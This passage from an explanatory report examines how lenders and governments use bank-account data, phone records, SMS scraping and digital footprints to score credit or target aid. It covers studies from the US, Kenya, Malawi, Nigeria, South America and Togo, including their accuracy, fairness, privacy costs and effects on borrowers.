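- *Accuracy.* How much does new data tell a lender about someone with a thin record? This is a question of fact, and the case for fuller records depends on the answer being "a lot". Aggarwal can grant that and keep the rest of the argument. For Nopper, an accurate record of a hard life may do more damage than a vague one.
- *Benefit to the people let in.* Approvals and repayments cannot settle whether borrowers end up better off, so someone has to follow them afterwards. There is also a dispute of value about the comparison. Supporters tend to compare a borrower's position with having no loan, while critics compare it with the terms that richer borrowers get.
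- *Misuse.* Researchers can, in principle, count how often records serve purposes other than the loan. Even with agreed figures, people could reasonably disagree about whether a likely but modest gain is worth a small chance of lasting harm, and about whether the lender or the borrower should make that choice.
- *The need for so much data.* If a year of bill payments does nearly all the work, phone and browsing data are hard to justify except for people who have no bills in their own name. If the extra sources add a lot, Robinson + Yu's line between mainstream and fringe data loses much of its force.
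- *Consent.* IFC relies on customers agreeing to share their data. Whether the cleaner could get the same $300 from a lender that asks for less is a fact that someone could check. How bad her alternatives must be before her agreement stops counting is a question of value, and better data on repayment will not answer it.

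## What bank-account data adds to lending decisions

Bank transactions have the plainest connection to loan repayment of all the new data lenders want, because they show whether money arrives regularly and whether any is left at the end of the month. Cash-flow underwriting means deciding on a loan from the money going into and out of the applicant's account. It took hold among US online lenders in the early 2010s, mostly in riskier parts of the market (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, *Sharpening the Focus*, 2025). Mainstream lenders have since adopted it, and the credit bureaus began selling cash-flow products in 2024 and 2025.

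### From permission to decision

The applicant gives permission, which in the US usually means entering the username and password for her online bank account. A data aggregator, a company that moves records between banks and other firms, then collects the account's history. Some lenders take bank statements instead and use software to extract the data. Lenders to small firms commonly ask for three months of history and rarely for more than six.

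The history consists of balances and a list of transactions, each with a date, an amount, a type and the description that appears on a bank statement. Software then sorts the transactions into categories. The aggregator that supplied data for FinRegLab's 2025 consumer study used 64, such as salary, refund, rent and loan payment. Money moved from savings to checking is not income, so FinRegLab removed any pair of equal payments that left one of a person's accounts and entered another within three days. To find regular income and bills, it looked for similar payments of more than $50 that recurred weekly, fortnightly or monthly, at least three times in three months.

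The lender uses the sorted list to compute features, the numbers that go into its model. Suppose a home carer with no credit file receives $2,400 in a typical month, spends $2,200, and has $550 in the bank. Her spending is 92% of her income, and her balance would cover a quarter of a month's spending. Other features record how often her balance fell below zero and how long ago she last overdrew. FinRegLab counted days with an overdraft or bounced payment rather than fees, because banks differ in how often they retry a payment and what they charge. It computed 1,976 features, covering several kinds of account and periods of 30 to 365 days.

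A model turns the features into a probability of default, *p*. The traditional method, logistic regression, gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*s are the features, and the *w*s are weights learned from past loans. XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, instead builds hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can learn, for example, that a low balance matters less for someone with a steady wage, which a single fixed weight cannot represent.

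Finally, the lender compares *p* with its cut-off. If it refuses the carer, US law requires it to tell her the main reasons.

### What the lender sees without asking

The lender wants to know whether the carer can repay, but her transaction descriptions also show payments to a clinic, a weekly gift to a church and spending on a betting site. They show money from relatives and from the friend who pays half the rent. A credit file contains almost none of this.

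A lender can learn a good deal from bank-account data without using the transaction descriptions. FinRegLab built one set of features from amounts, dates, balances and account types, and a second from the descriptions and the aggregator's categories. It noted that some lenders may prefer to avoid the descriptions, which are harder to process and to explain to people they refuse. Its final models could draw on both sets, so the results do not show how much accuracy the second set added. Comparing models with and without that set would help test Robinson + Yu's complaint that lenders collect more than they need.

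FinRegLab's results suggest that a small set of bank-data features may predict nearly as well as a much larger set. Its logistic models typically used 10 to 20 features, and the one that saw only bank data reached an AUC of 0.782. XGBoost, a more flexible method, reached 0.799 with nearly 2,000 more features to choose from.

Lenders can use bank-account data without holding the transactions, because credit bureaus and aggregators now sell features and scores computed from them. A lender could receive the carer's average balance without the name of her clinic, although the aggregator would still see all her transactions.

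### The consumer study of 2025

A 2019 FinRegLab study of six non-bank lenders was one of the first public tests of bank-account data. Flourish Ventures, an investment firm that counts FinRegLab as a partner, reports in its summary, *Six-Lender Study Finds Cash-Flow Data Useful for Extending Credit to Consumers*, that bank-account variables predicted repayment at all six companies, despite their different products and customers. FinRegLab adds that the variables provided information that credit scores did not fully capture, and that they seemed to work about equally well across demographic groups. The study did not determine how much of the benefit a lender could get from a better model without new data.

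FinRegLab's July 2025 study joined credit files from one of the three national bureaus to bank records from an aggregator, for people who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. The researchers used only information from before the account opened to predict whether the person would default within 12 months, mostly by falling 90 days behind. They built one logistic regression model and one XGBoost model on each of four sets of data: bank data alone, the bureau file alone, the two together, and bank data with an ordinary credit score. They then simulated a cautious lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 3%.

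| Data in the model | AUC, logistic | AUC, XGBoost | Approved, logistic | Approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau file | 0.865 | 0.883 | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Bureau file and bank data | 0.868 | 0.885 | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| Credit score and bank data | 0.870 | 0.872 | 66.3% | 65.6% |

A credit score alone had an AUC of 0.866 and approved 65.2% of applicants. Where the models had full bureau files, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised the AUC by about 2% and approvals by nearly 4%. Bank data raised the AUC by 0.3% to 0.7% and approvals by up to 1.6%. For every 1,000 applicants, switching to XGBoost led to about 25 more approvals, and bank data added about five more.

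This is a weak result for bank data, but it is little evidence about people with thin records, because the study included hardly any. The researchers matched bank records to credit files through a loan that appeared in both, so nobody without a credit file could enter the sample. Of the 424,546 people they analysed, only about 2,000 had no score under the most widely used models, and about 3,000 had a score but no more than two credit accounts. FinRegLab published no results for these two groups because it considered them too small to give reliable ones. It believes the gains would have been larger for these people but says it cannot be sure.

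The bank-only models come closest to a test because they ignore the credit file. Their best AUC of 0.80 is higher than the 0.72 that Blattner and Nelson found for an ordinary score among mortgage applicants with one or two accounts. But the 0.80 comes from a sample of people who mostly had good credit scores and fairly high incomes. The AUC fell to 0.76 for those with lower incomes and to 0.65 for those with recent serious credit trouble.

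There are other reasons for caution. FinRegLab tested its models on loans from the same year as the ones it trained them on, which tends to make a model look better than it is. It also had no data on people whom every lender had refused. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large card issuers, paid for the work. FinRegLab's 2026 report on managing machine-learning models drew on discussions with banks, so it does not supply the missing evidence.

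### Small firms whose owners have low scores

Howell and colleagues, working with FinRegLab, studied loans to small firms, for which lenders' usual information is poor. Lenders rely heavily on the firm's age and the owner's personal credit score, and this hurts owners who ran up debts while starting a business. The researchers used 38,021 loans that two online lenders made between 2015 and early 2024, 17% of which went bad. They trained one model on the owner's score, the firm's age and similar facts, and another on the same information plus features from recent bank statements.

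| Borrowers | AUC without bank data | AUC with bank data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.652 | 0.663 | 0.011 |
| Owner's score below 700 | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.015 |
| Firm under five years old | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.009 |
| Both | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.023 |

The gain was twice the average for young firms whose owners had low scores. Even so, the model correctly tells a defaulter from a repayer in this group only 62 times in 100, up from 60. Howell and colleagues also computed a ratio that is above one when bank data tends to lower a group's predicted risk and below one when it tends to raise it. The ratio was 7.6 for young firms with low-score owners and 1.7 for all young firms. Some of that is to be expected, because predicted risk has the most room to fall when it starts high.

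The study probably understates how much bank statements add to lending decisions. Both lenders had already used statements to choose borrowers, and signs of distress such as overdrafts were about five times as common among applicants as among borrowers. The model therefore had to find differences among firms that had already passed a similar test. But the lenders also required a personal credit score of at least 600 or 660 and at least a year in business, so the results do not cover owners with no score. Plaid, which collected the bank records for one of the lenders, helped fund the study.

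### When new data matters more than a better model

Di Maggio and colleagues reached a different conclusion from FinRegLab about where the gains come from. They studied Upstart, a US online personal-loan platform that considers applicants' education and job history. One of the three researchers works there. They compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart had developed with the CFPB for reporting to regulators. Upstart approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would have rejected, and offered them lower rates.

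In a 2022 draft, Di Maggio and colleagues also gave the traditional model the additional data and found that about two thirds of the improvement in AUC came from the data and one third from Upstart's more sophisticated method. In FinRegLab's study, the method contributed far more than the data.

The difference probably comes from who was in the samples. Upstart's borrowers had an average credit score of 653, while FinRegLab's sample leaned towards people with good scores and long files, which give a better method more to work with. The published version of the Upstart study supports this, since the gains for people with thin files came mainly from new data, while the better method added more where the credit file was fuller. If that holds for bank data too, FinRegLab's small average gain is a poor guide to what the home carer would get. But a degree and a job title are different evidence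 from a bank statement, and the Upstart study did not test bank transactions separately.

Di Maggio and colleagues also followed applicants over time and found that low-score applicants who got a loan were 2.8% less likely to default on a credit card than similar applicants who did not, and more likely to buy a first home. Upstart might have picked the better risks, so the researchers also compared people just either side of two cutoffs for automatic refusal: debts above 50% of income and bankruptcy in the past 36 months. The borrowers still did better. The loans cost an average of 22% a year, and most of them paid off credit cards, so some of the drop in card defaults over the following year is to be expected.

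Upstart's model already used data on education and jobs when the company announced in April 2022 that it would add a large number of new variables. Under an arrangement with the CFPB, Upstart had to tell the regulator about significant changes to the model. When the CFPB needed time to review the new variables, Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could add them without review.

### Who loses when prediction improves

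The break-even arithmetic implies that a better signal helps applicants whom a lender now refuses and threatens some of those it now accepts. FinRegLab's simulations show both effects. Among people with recent serious credit trouble, whom a cautious lender mostly refuses, adding bank data to the XGBoost model raised approvals from 13.1% to 15.0%. The most disappointing figures are those for people with low incomes, which FinRegLab defined as no more than $51,000 a year coming into their accounts:

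| Cut-off | Lower income, score alone | Lower income, score and bank data | Higher income, score alone | Higher income, score and bank data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 41.4% | 38.2% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| 5% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| 7% | 63.5% | 59.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

These are approval rates, and every model with bank data added uses logistic regression. Adding bank data shifted approvals from poorer applicants to richer ones at every cut-off. At the 3% cut-off, XGBoost with the bureau file alone approved the largest share of low-income people, 43%.

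FinRegLab stresses that, in return, fewer poor borrowers would get loans they could not repay. By a rough calculation, a lender with a 7% cut-off that adds bank data to its score would approve about 594 of every 1,000 low-income applicants instead of about 635. If 5% of the applicants would default, as in the sample, the lender would approve about 8 of those 50 people instead of about 11. It would therefore avoid three defaults by refusing some 40 more people, most of whom would have repaid. The simulation gave extra weight to people with low scores, so the true default rate behind it was probably higher, but even at 10% the lender would avoid only six defaults.

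The study may exaggerate this effect because it measured income from the same bank records that went into the models, and people did not always link all their accounts. Someone who linked only one of two accounts would look poor to the researchers and get a high risk score from the model. A lender could turn down a real applicant who did the same.

In the Upstart study, Di Maggio and colleagues found that the people whom only the traditional model would accept were older and had longer credit histories, but were less likely to have gone to college. If every lender adopted a model like Upstart's, someone with a thirty-year credit history and no degree might find it harder to borrow.

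Better prediction can also change prices. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning, and they tested two possible reasons. A flexible model might infer a borrower's race from a combination of other facts even when the lender leaves race out, which they call triangulation. Or it might fit the relation between those facts and default more closely, and so spread its predictions more widely. In their simulated market, the gap in interest rates grew mainly because of the closer fit, so removing every proxy for race would not have closed most of it.

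Bank data could make triangulation easier, because payments to a particular church or a money-transfer service can be clues to religion or origin. FinRegLab's results on approvals are fairly reassuring. At the 3% cut-off, the approval gap between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants narrowed from 12.3 points with a logistic model using bureau files to 11.2 points with XGBoost using both bureau files and bank data. But FinRegLab did not simulate interest rates, which were Fuster and colleagues' main concern.

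### People whom bank data cannot reach

Cash-flow underwriting requires a bank account with enough activity. FinRegLab estimates that 18 to 40 million US adults without a usable credit history could be scored from such an account. The upper figure is too high because it starts from 50 million people without a score. FinRegLab reached that number by applying the CFPB's original 2010 shares to the 2023 adult population, while Kambara's figures for 2020 put it at about 32 million. The 18 million figure looks like an arithmetic error, since its assumptions would yield about 33 million.

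The same reasoning gives a smaller range with the newer count. About 6.4% of US adults have no bank account. If all of them also lack a credit score, roughly 16 million people have an account but no score. Under FinRegLab's more optimistic assumption that 80% of people without a score have an account, the number is about 26 million.

Having a bank account doesn't always give a lender usable data. FinRegLab started with 750,266 people who already used an aggregator's services and dropped 43% of them because their bank records were unreliable or did not include six months of history from a main checking account. Anyone who has just opened an account, such as a recent immigrant, would not meet the six-month requirement at first. People who don't bank online face another obstacle. In the opinion piece *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, Shah (2026) blames the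 reliance on usernames and passwords and argues that the technology to replace them already exists. Many people in poorer countries have no account at all, and a lender is most likely to find records for them on a phone.

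## What phone records and other digital traces can predict

Phone operators keep call records, which show who called or texted whom, when, for how long and from which mast. These records cover many people who have never had a bank account. In 2012 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and a local bank launched M-Shwari, which offered small loans and used phone use to score applicants. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) count more than 68 digital loan products that followed, and report that 27% of Kenyans had taken out such a loan.

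### From a call log to a score

Björkegren and Grissen turn a call log into a score, starting with single events such as a three-minute call on a Tuesday evening through a mast near the market. They count these events by day, hour, contact and place, so one list might hold the number of calls a person made on each of the last 112 days. Then they summarise each list by its average, spread, trend and any cycle. This produces about 5,500 indicators per person, which a model weights using data on past borrowers.

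They preferred indicators with a plausible link to repayment, partly because a model that hunts through everything can latch on to coincidences:

- Phone use that repeats every month may mean a salary, while a market trader's use may follow market days.
- Steady use may mean that someone manages their balance carefully.
- People whose calls others return may have stronger social ties to draw on.
- Calls during working hours, and movement between masts, may say something about employment.

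The results did not always fit the reasoning. The strongest of the example indicators reported measured how far one regular rhythm dominated a person's daily texting, and people with a more dominant rhythm repaid slightly less often. No single indicator had a correlation with repayment above about 0.16, so the model's accuracy depends on combining many weak signals.

They counted each person's contacts but ignored who those contacts were, because they did not want someone's chance of a loan to depend on their friends. This avoids the harm Madden and colleagues warned of, in which poor people get lower scores for knowing other poor people. A lender with the same data could still choose to use the contacts' identities.

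### A test on phone bills

The data came from a phone company in a middle-income South American country where 34% of adults had bank accounts. The company wanted to move prepaid customers to monthly bills, which in effect gave each about $30 of credit a month. It wanted to learn who would pay, so it accepted customers with good, bad and no credit histories. Most lenders have repayment data only on people they judged safe, so this is an unusually good test. Of the 7,068 customers who switched, 11% fell more than 15 days behind. The company then cut off their service and reported them to the credit bureau.

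Björkegren and Grissen compared models that used bureau files with models that used call records from before the switch. These are the AUCs:

| Model | All customers, same period | No bureau file, same period | All customers, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau file, logistic regression | 0.565 | none possible | 0.550 |
| Phone, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.595 |
| Phone, random forest | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.631 |
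| Phone, regression within weeks | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.593 |
| Phone, random forest within weeks | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.641 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the same-period test, the model learned from four fifths of the customers and predicted the rest, who had switched during the same months. A lender can't do that, because it has to judge next year's applicants from last year's loans. The last column is closer to a lender's position, because the models learned from the earlier half of the customers and predicted the later half.

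The two standard phone models did much worse on the later customers. The share of customers who paid and their phone habits both varied from week to week, so the models had partly learned patterns specific to certain weeks. The "within weeks" models, which compare only people who switched at about the same time, scored lower at first, but the random forest version performed about as well on the later customers as it had before. An AUC of about 0.64 is therefore a fairer estimate of this method's performance than 0.76, although it comes from a single later period.

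The most quoted result is that the riskiest fifth of customers defaulted 2.8 times as often as the safest fifth. It comes from testing the within-week random forest on data from the same period. The average default rate was 11%, so if risk rose evenly across the five groups, the rate would be roughly 6% in the safest group and 16% in the riskiest, where about five in six people would still have paid.

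Phone records predicted default better than credit bureau files in every test, but the bureau files were a weak benchmark. Only 16% of customers had three or more firms reporting on them, and the bureau models did little better than guessing. Adding bureau data to the phone data raised the best AUC only from 0.760 to 0.772. If the company had used bureau data to accept only the safer half of the customers with files, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted, compared with 8.3% if it had used phone data.

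The most important result for people with thin records is that the phone models ranked the 1,025 customers with no bureau file about as well as they ranked everyone else. The default rate was only 6.6% among those whose phone scores would have put them in the safer half of customers with files. A lender that relied on the bureau could not have identified them.

The result may not carry over to cash loans, because a phone company can cut off the number of a borrower who doesn't pay. The company also chose people who used their phones more than average, so Björkegren and Grissen deleted calls from the data to imitate lighter users. Accuracy held until spending fell to around $1 a month. During the data collection, Grissen worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a credit-scoring firm that found the phone company for the study. The phone company later adopted a similar system.

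### How Nairobi lenders do it now

*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) is a rare account of how lenders build these scores in practice. Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi from February to November 2025, observed four startups and interviewed 30 people who worked in lending, data science and policy. The companies appear under false names.

Most startups in Kenya cannot get call records. Safaricom, which has about 50 million subscribers in a country of 56 million people and runs M-Pesa, the service most Kenyans use to send and receive money by phone, does not want to share its data. But M-Pesa and banks text customers after every transaction. With the user's permission, a loan app can read those messages and rebuild the account statement from them, a method known as SMS scraping. The head of one startup compared this to reading people's emailed receipts in the United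 States. A product manager at a bank that also uses the method called it "snooping" and said the rebuilt records were not fully accurate.

People have to teach the software what the messages mean. One interviewee's team labelled 50,000 texts for a Silicon Valley company entering Kenya. The client's categories included names, times, amounts and utilities, and the team suggested adding "sports betting" and "food" based on its local knowledge. At the startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot, a senior employee once spent four hours reading transactions by hand to work out how people earned and spent their money.

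Companies can compute hundreds of features from this data, but their finished models usually contain fewer than 20. The Moonshot employee said that companies boasting of thousands were doing public relations. A data scientist at a large bank described using plain logistic regression. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study from Rwanda which found that airtime purchases alone predicted about as well as fuller data.

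This bears on Robinson + Yu's complaint about needless data. A model with 15 inputs might need only a few totals from the borrower's M-Pesa messages, but the app that computes them may also read texts about health, food and family. The startup head who compared texts to receipts said a customer profile could show whether someone gambles, where they eat and details of their healthcare. The phone also stores contacts whom a debt collector might call.

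Moonshot's first model relied mainly on the total money moving through a person's account over six months, on the reasonable theory that someone with a high cash flow would easily repay a loan of 500 shillings, about $4. The employee recalled that only "something like 20%" of the loans were repaid. He thought people with high cash flow borrowed from five or six lenders at once, didn't mind small penalties, and paid when they felt like it. This is one person's memory of an early experiment, and his explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that data that helps lenders in one market may not help in another. Account flows helped the lenders in FinRegLab's studies, but those lenders also had credit files and bigger debts to collect.

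Later models do better, but not by much. The Kenyan lenders measure accuracy by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. The bank's data scientist considered a Gini of 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) decent for a new applicant and 0.6 (an AUC of 0.80) good for an existing customer, so a decent Kenyan model for new applicants is about as accurate as the South American phone model was on later customers. Another bank manager said that 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers typically default, that a better score might bring this down to 15% or 10% but no lower, and that good repeat customers cover the losses. Lenders therefore learn much of what is useful about a borrower by lending to them once and seeing whether they repay.

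Checks for warning signs can also flag ordinary behaviour. Moonshot checks whether many loan applications come from the same device, which is a sensible test for fraud, but phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poor families in towns. IFC had a similar worry about women who share a phone. Operators also reissue disused numbers, so a new owner can be linked to a stranger's unpaid loan.

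Leaving signals out has drawbacks too, although the best Kenyan example is hard to interpret. The government's Hustler Fund, which has offered small phone loans since 2022, ignored information on sports betting and account turnover because existing scores excluded most people. An engineer at a phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that repayment was well below 40%, compared with around 60% for the industry. But the president had also announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, which gave people less reason to repay.

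### Traces from a website visit

A lender can collect some data without asking for access to anything. Researchers use the term "digital footprint" for the information people leave simply by visiting or registering on a website. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) lists the customer's device, its operating system, how the customer reached the site and the time of day they applied.

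Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, found that a few simple digital footprint variables predicted default as well as credit bureau scores did. In their 2018 draft, which used more than 250,000 observations, they made the stronger claim that footprints could outperform the scores. The draft also reported that footprints worked about as well for customers the bureau could not score as for those it could. Footprints and scores carry partly different information, so a lender can predict default better by using both.

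This is better evidence for fringe data than Robinson + Yu had in 2014, but it doesn't settle whether lenders should use such data. An applicant who owns a cheap phone has done nothing wrong and can't easily get a better one. VoxEU's *Digital footprints and credit scoring* raises the concern that lenders will use more kinds of traces as people connect more devices, which would further reduce privacy and create more scope for discrimination.

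### When borrowers learn the rules

A score based on behaviour works only while people behave as they did in the data used to train the model. A data scientist at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had worked out that moving more money through their accounts raised their credit limits. The bank responded by giving the credit bureau's score 85% of the weight and its own score 15%.

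In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how easily people can change their phone use to affect how software classifies them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that tracked how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. In some weeks the app paid people for one action, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. In others it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone whose phone use made the software classify them as a high earner.

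People readily changed behaviour that took little effort. Each extra US cent of reward per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while the same reward for calling more people during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person. Outgoing messages were easier to fake than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to fake than measures of variation. When people were asked to act like high earners without being told the software's rule, they tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, although the rule linked high earnings to fewer texts and more calls. Once they could see the rule, they changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded.

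The researchers then built a scoring rule that allows for this. In simplified form, someone who would normally do *x* of something does

*x* + *γ* · *β* / *c*

once they know that each extra unit earns *β*. Here *c* is how costly the behaviour is to change and *γ* is how good the person is at gaming. An ordinary model chooses *β* to fit the old behaviour, *x*. Theirs chooses *β* to fit the behaviour people will show after they learn the rule, so it puts less weight on anything cheap to fake. For income, it cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only an eighth.

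Gaming a rule does harm mostly when some people find it easier than others, because that changes how people are ranked. Someone at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, so a known rule starts to reward skill at gaming. Revealing the ordinary rule increased its average error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when revealed, had an error only 8% higher than the ordinary rule had when secret. That weakens the argument that lenders must keep their scoring secret.

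The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about prediction. Twelve phone behaviours together explained only 2.4% of the differences in participants' incomes, and the typical error was as large as the typical reward. Real borrowers have more at stake and more time to learn than the participants did, so they might try harder to game a rule.

Some gaming is harmless or even useful. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed qualifying for bigger loans among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. But paying for extra texts costs a poor borrower money and benefits only the phone company.

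Rajan and Xiong built a mathematical model of a lender that expects this. With more data, the lender trusts a good-looking profile more and offers it a lower interest rate. That makes faking a good profile more rewarding, so weak borrowers fake more and the data gets worse. A lender whose borrowers can see how much data it uses does best to limit itself, even if extra data is free. When borrowers cannot see this, the lender cannot credibly promise restraint, so it uses all the data it can get. Rules that force lenders to disclose what they collect can therefore help the lenders themselves.

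The model also suggests that a right to withhold data can help every borrower. Weak borrowers can join those who withhold data for privacy instead of faking a profile. The data that people do share is then more reliable, and good borrowers who share get better terms. This is more hopeful than the evidence from Chile, where lenders treated missing information as a warning, but it is a theoretical result and depends on some good borrowers withholding data for their own reasons.

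### Choosing who gets aid in Togo

Governments can use the same records to find people in need. When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. It launched Novissi, a cash programme that enrolled and paid people by phone, at first mainly around the capital. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. It had enough money for 29% of those who registered there.

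Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, helped design the selection and tested it. They surveyed 8,915 phone users from those areas, estimated how poor each one was, and trained a model to predict poverty from call records, mobile-money payments and data use. The model then gave every subscriber on Togo's two networks a score. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% of phone users that each method would miss:

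| Method of choosing | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
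| Full proxy means test | no data | 37% |

A proxy means test estimates a household's spending from facts that are easy to check, such as what it owns. Methods like this need details about every household, which means a full register that Togo did not have. The phone method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the poorest people than choosing by area did, but 9% to 35% more than the methods that need a register.

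The phone method was the best of those available for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. Nationally, giving priority to farm workers did slightly better than using phone data. The register may be less accurate in use than in this comparison, because Aiken and colleagues built and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, and such tests lose accuracy as they age. In the rural comparison, the measure of who was poor also came from a proxy means test.

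Predictions from phone data quickly become less accurate. When the model or the records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the method gains over choosing recipients by area. A government that keeps using the method therefore needs new surveys and call records, so one-off emergency access to call records can easily become regular access.

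The operators supplied records for 5.8 million subscribers for a programme meant to pay about 60,000 people, which is a lot of exposure for the number helped. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and got consent from the people they surveyed before linking their answers to their records. They acknowledge that others can often identify some of the people in coded records like these. In return, the poorest people in some of the poorest places received about $10 every two weeks during a lockdown, and a slower, less intrusive method might have come too late.

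Registration also limited the programme's reach. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47% of the poorest. Multiplied together, these rates suggest the programme reached about 14% of the poorest voters there, though the steps overlap and the true figure could be quite different.

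People without phones could not take part in Novissi, which paid only through mobile money, so choosing recipients differently would not have helped them. Aiken and colleagues found that, among phone users, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But in rural Togo only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018 and 2019, while 71% of men did. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

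## What happens to people once they are let in

A phone score can help a lender find people who will repay, but, as Aggarwal noted, that does not make the loan good for them. A lender can even make money when most customers pay late or not at all, as with Kutchova, a loan service that the phone company Airtel offers in Malawi with a local bank. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, analysed every Kutchova loan from July 2019 to May 2020. Customers repaid 38% of the loans in full and on time, 47% in full but late, 4% in part and 11% not at all. The average loan still brought in about 105% of the amount lent.

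Late fees made up much of the difference. The lender charges 10% for the first 15 days, adds 12.5% if the borrower misses the deadline, and adds another 10% after 15 more days. On the smallest loan of 1,000 kwacha (about $1.40), a punctual borrower owes 1,100 kwacha, while someone 15 days late owes 1,325. Late payers raise the margin, *r*, in the break-even formula, so the lender can tolerate more defaults. Its most profitable customers pay late but do pay. Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that the scoring firm was predicting only repayment, and they expect future scores to take late fees into account. Such a model would favour people who struggle to pay on time.

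### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing borrowers with people who did not borrow can give a misleading measure of a loan's benefit, because the two groups may already differ before the loan. Suppose a lender approves applicants who earn $150 a month on average, refuses those who earn $100, and the loans change nothing. A year later the borrowers still earn $50 a month more, which could be mistaken for an effect of the loans. The comparison can also understate the benefit. Many people borrow because a child is ill or a job has ended, so borrowers can look worse off than their neighbours even when the loan helped.

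A lender can avoid this problem by ignoring its score for some applicants, chosen at random. These applicants differ only by chance from those it treats as usual. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial with a Nigerian loan app that scores people on their smartphone use. Of 46,937 new applicants, half got automatic approval unless the app suspected fraud, and the rest had to pass the usual cut-off. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) uses random approvals by a Kenyan lender, which had been making them since 2018 to check whether its model was refusing good customers.

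Researchers can also make use of a strict cut-off. Someone just above it and someone just below it are nearly the same kind of person, but only one of them can borrow. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, applied this method to M-Shwari, the Kenyan phone-loan service, and Brailovskaya and colleagues applied it to Kutchova. The M-Shwari study estimates this equation:

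*Y* = *α* + *β*·*D* + *γ*₁·(*X* − *c*) + *γ*₂·(*X* − *c*)·*D* + *ε*

*Y* is an outcome (such as whether a family went without medicine), *X* is the person's score and *c* is the cut-off. *D* is 1 for people above the cut-off and 0 for people below it, and *ε* is everything else that affects the outcome. The two *γ* terms fit a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off, because people with higher scores may be better off anyway. The jump between the lines at the cut-off is *β*, the effect of being allowed to borrow.

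This works only if people cannot deliberately raise their scores above the cut-off. M-Shwari customers don't know their scores, and Bharadwaj and colleagues saw no sign of crowding just above the cut-off. The result also applies only to people near the cut-off, who made up about 15% of M-Shwari's new customers.

| | Comparison | People in the analysis | Typical loan | Price | Time until measurement |
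|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | Either side of a cut-off | 4,136 | $4.80 | 7.5% for 30 days | At least 18 months |
| Kutchova, Malawi | Either side of a cut-off | About 4,000 | $1.40 | 10% for 15 days, plus late fees | 3 to 9 months |
| Loan app, Nigeria | Random approval | 1,618 | $15 | 15% to 22% a month | About 3 months |
| Loan app, Kenya | Random approval, then matching | 5,023 borrowers, 4,352 refused applicants | $36 | 15% for 27 days | About 5 months |

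### Small loans and modest gains

About 34% of the M-Shwari customers who qualified took a loan. Among customers just below the cut-off for qualifying, 46% had a loan of any kind. The share was 11 percentage points higher among those just above it. They had not cut back on other borrowing, so the new loans added to their total borrowing.

The main benefit was that households coped better with shocks such as an illness, a death or a lost job. Nearly nine in ten had suffered one in the previous six months. About 68% of affected households below the cut-off had gone without something as a result, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower above it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no effect on savings or assets, which is unsurprising because people above the cut-off had borrowed only about $10 more in total over 18 months.

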